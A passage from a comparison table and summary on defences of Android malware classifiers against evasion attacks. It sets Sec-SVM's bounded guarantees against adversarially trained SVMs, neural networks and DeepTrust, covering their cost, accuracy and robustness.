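| Sec-SVM | More than s/c changes, with c limited in advance | Low for each pair of bounds | About 2 points lower than Drebin in the ELSA benchmark | None in training, but a simulated attack can help choose the bounds |
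| SVM with adversarial training | More than s/c changes, with c known only after training | Repeated attacks and retraining | F1 lower by 1 to 13.5 points | Strong |
| Sec-SVM with adversarial training | Same as Sec-SVM | Repeated attacks and retraining | F1 lower by 10 to 18 points | Strong, but less so than for the SVM when training on APG |
| Neural network with adversarial training | No such simple formula | Often high | Sometimes almost none | Strong |
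| DeepTrust | No such simple formula | Two adversarially trained networks and two supporting models | About 1 point higher than Drebin in the ELSA benchmark, with more false alarms | Strong, and untested against attacks designed for it |

Sec-SVM's guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses, but it often covers only a few feature changes, and a single piece of inserted code may change that many features. Adversarial training can stop attacks that change many more features, but only experiments can show which attacks it stops, and those results may change when attackers find new modifications.
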